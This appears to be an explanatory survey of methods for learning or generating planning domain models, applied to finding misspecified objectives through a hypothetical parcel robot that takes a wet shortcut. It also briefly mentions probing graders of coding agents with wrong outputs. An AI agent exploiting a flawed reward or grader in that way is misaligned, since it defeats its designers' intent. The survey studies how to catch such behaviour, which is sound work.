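A recent result shows that a program can learn a correct model from traces that record only actions. The result requires every action to be fully described, as in "move from the start to the hall", whereas a robot's log might just contain "go to the hall". *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) calls such assumptions unrealistic. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) build on the result in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, working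 out when a program can still recover an equivalent model from partial descriptions of the actions and few or no facts about the states.

Images make this harder. In an example from *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), the gripper or the block is out of sight after a "pick-up" action, so the picture doesn't show whether the robot is holding the block.

The theoretical guarantees assume that a planning model of the right form produced the traces, which is true of a benchmark but only roughly true of a real building. A bigger problem for finding bad behaviour is that the traces may not cover it. If the parcel robot's recordings contain only deliveries by the dry route, the learned model may have no action for going through the door, in which case searching the model will never find the wet route. Recordings of an untrained agent moving at random would probably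 be more useful.

Sreedharan and Katz point out that much of the work on learning models aims for "safe" ones, which allow only plans that are certain to work. That makes sense for controlling a robot, but an engineer looking for bad behaviour needs a model that also allows plans nobody has tried.

### Language models as authors

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues had GPT-4 write PDDL for 41 actions, one at a time. They ran the process twice, because a fact that GPT-4 introduced for a later action could reveal a missing precondition in an earlier one. The validator VAL caught syntax errors, and people caught factual errors such as missing effects. A planner could then solve 48 tasks with the corrected models.

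Later, *FixMyPlan* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, 2025) proposes replacing the people with a language model, which would translate each plan into English, judge whether its steps make sense and repair the domain model accordingly. The paper reports no results.

In April 2026, *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* measured how much automatic feedback helps. A language model writes a domain model from an English description and then revises it in response to two kinds of message:

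- **Plan feedback.** VAL runs known good plans through the model and reports where they fail.
- **Landmark feedback.** A landmark is a set of actions of which every correct plan must contain at least one. A planner produces plans from the new model, and the language model hears about any landmark they miss.

If a Blocksworld model omits the precondition that a block must be clear before it is picked up, plan feedback can't reveal the error, because the good plans still work. Landmark feedback can reveal it by identifying a step that every correct plan must include. When block B is on block A, every correct plan for holding A must first take B off, but the faulty model allows a plan that just picks up A. However, the researchers computed the landmarks from the correct model, so somebody would have to supply them for a new task.

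To score a model, the researchers took the share of the correct model's plans that work in the new model and the share of the new model's plans that work in the correct one, then averaged the two. A model that accepts every good plan, but half of whose own plans are wrong, scores 75%. These are the results for GPT-5 mini, over 20 attempts at each of eight domains:

| Feedback | Average score | Perfect scores out of 160 |
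|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17 |
| Plans, one message at a time | 64% | 31 |
| Landmarks, one message at a time | 71% | 35 |
| Both, with a search over which message to send | 71% | 34 |

At best, about one model in five got a perfect score, which covers only a sample of plans for five problems. The search stops once all the known good plans work, so an overly permissive model can end it immediately.

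With both kinds of feedback and search, scores rose from about 41% to 75% on the three domains the researchers had designed themselves, but fell slightly on two classic domains, Blocksworld and an elevator problem. An agent's task will usually be more like the new domains, so feedback should help with it. GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, and stronger models may well need less help.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model decide when to edit the PDDL files, check their syntax or run a planner. The model can also ask a second language model to review a plan. The reviewer sees the English description but not the PDDL, so mistakes in the PDDL can't bias its review. In one task, a robot arm moves rings between pegs, and language models often wrote domain models that let the arm take a ring from underneath another. This is the same mistake as the forgotten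 "clear", and the reviewer can catch it.

The researchers then ran each plan in a separate environment that the language model never had access to. The plans worked for 89.6% of 106 problems from four domains, compared with at most 45.3% for adapted versions of earlier PDDL-writing methods and 74.5% for language models that planned directly.

This is an impressive result for getting tasks done, but the evaluation tests one plan per problem. A model of the parcel task that left out the water or the door could still pass by producing any successful delivery. Laule and colleagues do not claim that their models are equivalent to the correct ones.

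Language models can translate goals too. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models goals written by video game testers. Each translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best translated 96%. The researchers attribute the errors partly to ambiguous wording and to things the domain model couldn't express. The best model's 4% error rate is low, but any mistranslated goal is itself a misspecified objective.

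### Comparing a new model with a trusted one

*D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) presents a tool that can prove that two domain models solve the same problems. The paper defines a model's reach set as all pairs of states (s, s′) where some sequence of actions leads from s to s′. Two models are functionally equivalent if the predicates of one can be renamed to match the other's so that both models have the same reach set for any set of objects.

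D-VAL checks whether two models are equivalent without listing these states. It first uses a planner to find and remove redundant actions, meaning those with the same effect as a sequence of other actions. It then uses a constraint solver to look for a consistent way to match the predicates and remaining actions of one model to those of the other. If it finds one, the models are equivalent.

The researchers tested D-VAL on 75 pairs of models, each made up of one of 13 competition domains and an altered version of it. D-VAL needed less than 43 seconds for every domain and never gave a wrong answer. In four of the domains, however, two or more actions have similar effects. For these domains, D-VAL can prove that two models are equivalent but not that they differ, so it reported no conclusion for the versions that should have differed.

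When the researchers deleted an action from a hiking domain, D-VAL still classified the two versions as equivalent. This surprised them, but it was correct because three other actions in sequence have the same effect as the deleted one.

Equivalence is a weak requirement for checking objectives. If neither parcel model records what happens to the floor, the short and long routes have the same modeled result. D-VAL could then treat a shortcut through the corridor as redundant and classify a model with the shortcut as equivalent to one without it.

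D-VAL's larger limitation is that it needs a trusted model for comparison, and anyone who had one for the agent's task could use it directly. D-VAL can still check whether a faster or tidier version of a trusted model solves the same problems, and researchers can use it to test learning methods on domains where the correct model is known.

### Starting with a model that allows everything

Sreedharan and Katz avoid the need for an accurate model by starting with one that is absurdly permissive. Every action is possible in every state, makes every fact true and makes none false, so any single action appears to achieve the goal. The program then corrects the model by trying its plans in a simulator:

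1. A planner finds several different plans that reach the goal in the current model.
2. The simulator runs them. If one reaches the goal, the program stops.
3. When an action works, the program removes any supposed effect that didn't happen and records any fact that became false. It also drops possible preconditions that weren't true at the time.
4. When an action fails, the program concludes that it needs at least one fact that was false at the time, and keeps every such fact as a possibility.
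5. The planner tries again with the corrected model.

(The printed formula for facts that become false has the two states the wrong way round, but the text describes the rule correctly.)

Suppose an agent in Blocksworld tries to pick up block A while block B is on top of it, and fails. As in hitting-set repair, the failure leaves "clear" and "already holding" as possible preconditions. If the agent later picks up A when A is clear, that success rules out "already holding". Unlike in hitting-set repair, the simulator labels each attempt as a success or failure.

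At every stage, the model allows every plan that works in the simulator. Sreedharan and Katz prove that, if a path to the goal exists, the program will find one after a finite number of steps. The proof requires a complete planner and a task with finitely many states and no randomness.

The tests covered 17 problems, with time limits of 10 or 30 minutes. An ordinary learner that explores partly at random solved 4, and the basic method solved 7. A version in which a person tells the program which actions are of the same kind, so that what it learns about picking up a red block also applies to a green one, solved 16. On the 15 standard planning problems, this version took between about 600 and 620,000 samples from the simulator. The paper doesn't score the finished models for accuracy, and they may still be quite wrong about actions that didn't matter for the goal.

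Sreedharan and Katz wanted to help agents learn faster, but an engineer could use the same loop to look for bad behaviour. For the parcel robot, the goal would be "parcel at desk and floor touched". The planner would at some point propose going through the door, and the simulator would let the robot through. The model would never include the author's belief about the lock.

If the loop instead ran out of plans, the engineer would know that no such delivery was possible from that starting state in the simulator. Finding a plan wouldn't show that training favours it, so the engineer would still have to compare the plan's reward with that of an acceptable trip. Nobody appears to have tried this.

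### No fact for "wet"

A person still has to give Sreedharan and Katz's program its list of facts, along with examples for training a classifier to recognise each one. Suppose the list for the parcel task includes the robot's location and the door but not water. The model then represents a wet corridor and a dry one as the same state. It therefore can't be searched for wet floors, repaired by adding a rule about them, or used to produce an explanation that mentions them.

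In *Domain Concretization from Examples*, Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang (2020) try to detect a fact missing from a model by using the behaviour of a person who knows it. In their example, a robot delivers objects from a 3D printer and has no concept of temperature. Its teacher applies coolant to a hot object before delivering it, but the best plan in the robot's model is to deliver the object immediately. If the teacher is competent, a plan longer than the model requires means that the model lacks something.

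The program then adds a new, unnamed predicate to the preconditions and effects of actions and looks for the smallest set of changes that explains the teacher's plans. Each plan must work in the changed model, and no shorter plan can work there. Several models usually fit, so the robot chooses a plan that succeeds in as many of them as possible.

In tests on two planning domains, a robot that used the incomplete model failed every test problem, while one that used this method solved them all. The researchers had supplied enough demonstrations to ensure that success, so the more informative result is that 2 to 6 were enough. The search gets much slower with each missing predicate. With one missing, their sampling method took less than three minutes. With three missing in a domain about planetary rovers, only a version that handled one demonstration at a time finished, and it took about seven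 hours.

The parcel author would demonstrate the long route, and the program would notice that a shorter one exists. It would probably add an unnamed condition to the short route, and the robot would stay dry. But the author took the long route because they believed the door was locked, so the new condition would stand for "unlocked". Sharma and colleagues assume that the teacher's model is complete, but here the teacher's model is wrong. A person would have to work out what the condition ought to mean.

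Other methods use failures to add predicates to the task model's vocabulary. In *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025), a robot tries its skills in various orders, chosen to produce a mix of successes and failures. If the task model predicts that two attempts at a skill will both succeed and only one does, the vocabulary may be missing a distinction. The program then shows an AI model images of the two attempts and asks for a predicate that separates them. The program keeps the predicate only if it also helps explain the other attempts. *ExoPredicator* (2025) also asks a language model for new predicates after a failed run.

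Neither method would find "wet" if the parcel robot crosses wet floors as easily as dry ones, because there would be no failure to explain. An engineer could instead label trips by whether the author approves of them. Given an approved trip through a dry corridor and a rejected trip through a wet one, the same procedure might well produce "the floor is wet". This would be a new use of the method, and somebody would still have to see a wet trip and reject it.

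### Larger vocabularies and larger searches

A model that included every fact that might matter would soon become impractical to search. Bercher and colleagues point out that a predicate such as "at(package, location)" produces one fact for every combination of package and location. Ten packages and 20 locations give 200 facts, which have about 10⁶⁰ combinations of true and false. Most of these are impossible because a package can be in only one place, but that still leaves 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, arrangements.

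Recording whether each location is wet adds only 20 facts. If the floors stay as they are during a delivery, the number of states reachable from one start doesn't grow, but there are about a million starting patterns of wet and dry floors to check. If floors can get wet or dry out during a delivery, a single search may have to cover all those patterns.

The number of samples Sreedharan and Katz's method needs can rise quickly as the problem grows. In a puzzle about fetching a key and opening a door, it took about 24,000 samples on a 5-by-5 grid and 6.7 million on a 16-by-16 grid.

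### What a proof about the model says about the agent

A planning model is an abstraction, so one of its states can stand for many real situations. According to Yang and colleagues, a good abstraction should be sound, meaning that every plan it allows works in reality, and complete, meaning that it contains a plan whenever a workable one exists. An engineer searching for bad behaviour needs soundness to trust a counterexample and completeness to trust a search that finds none.

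| Model | The search finds a bad plan | An exhaustive search finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Allows only what certainly works | The agent can do it | The agent may still do something bad |
| Allows everything not yet ruled out | It may be impossible | The agent can't do it |
| Too strict in places and too permissive in others | It may be impossible | The agent may still do something bad |

Models written by people or language models usually belong in the last row. The second row describes Sreedharan and Katz's method, whose guarantee covers only the simulator. If the real robot can squeeze past a barrier that the simulator treats as solid, the proof doesn't apply to that route.

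A sound and complete model can still omit whether the floor is wet. Both properties concern whether plans work, and the robot's plan works on a wet or dry floor. A proof that the robot never enters a forbidden state is useful only if the model represents that state differently from the permitted ones.

### Replaying counterexamples

These objections are serious for anyone who wants a proof of safety, but much less so for someone looking for mistakes. If an inaccurate model produces a bad plan, an engineer can test it by running it in the agent's own environment. If the plan works there and earns a high reward, the objective has a problem, however inaccurate the model was.

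For the parcel robot, a planner could use a rough map that has doors and corridors but no water. The planner proposes the route through the door because it is the shortest. The engineer runs this route in the simulator and finds that the actual reward function scores it above the long route. The author then watches a recording and, if the simulator shows water, sees the robot walk through a puddle. The author can notice this even though the search had no fact for "wet".

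In other tasks the unwanted behaviour may not have the highest return, so the engineer should replay several different plans. Sreedharan and Katz's planner already produces ten at a time, choosing plans that differ in the actions they use.

Replaying a plan is harder when its outcome depends partly on chance. A plan that works once in ten tries may not be worth learning, so the engineer has to run each plan repeatedly and average the returns. Running a harmful plan in a real building could also cause the damage the check is meant to prevent, which is a good reason to use a detailed simulator first.

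For coding agents, a replay can be almost exact because it runs in the same sandbox where the agent will train. Fuzzers and attacker models already do this when they run wrong outputs through the real grader.
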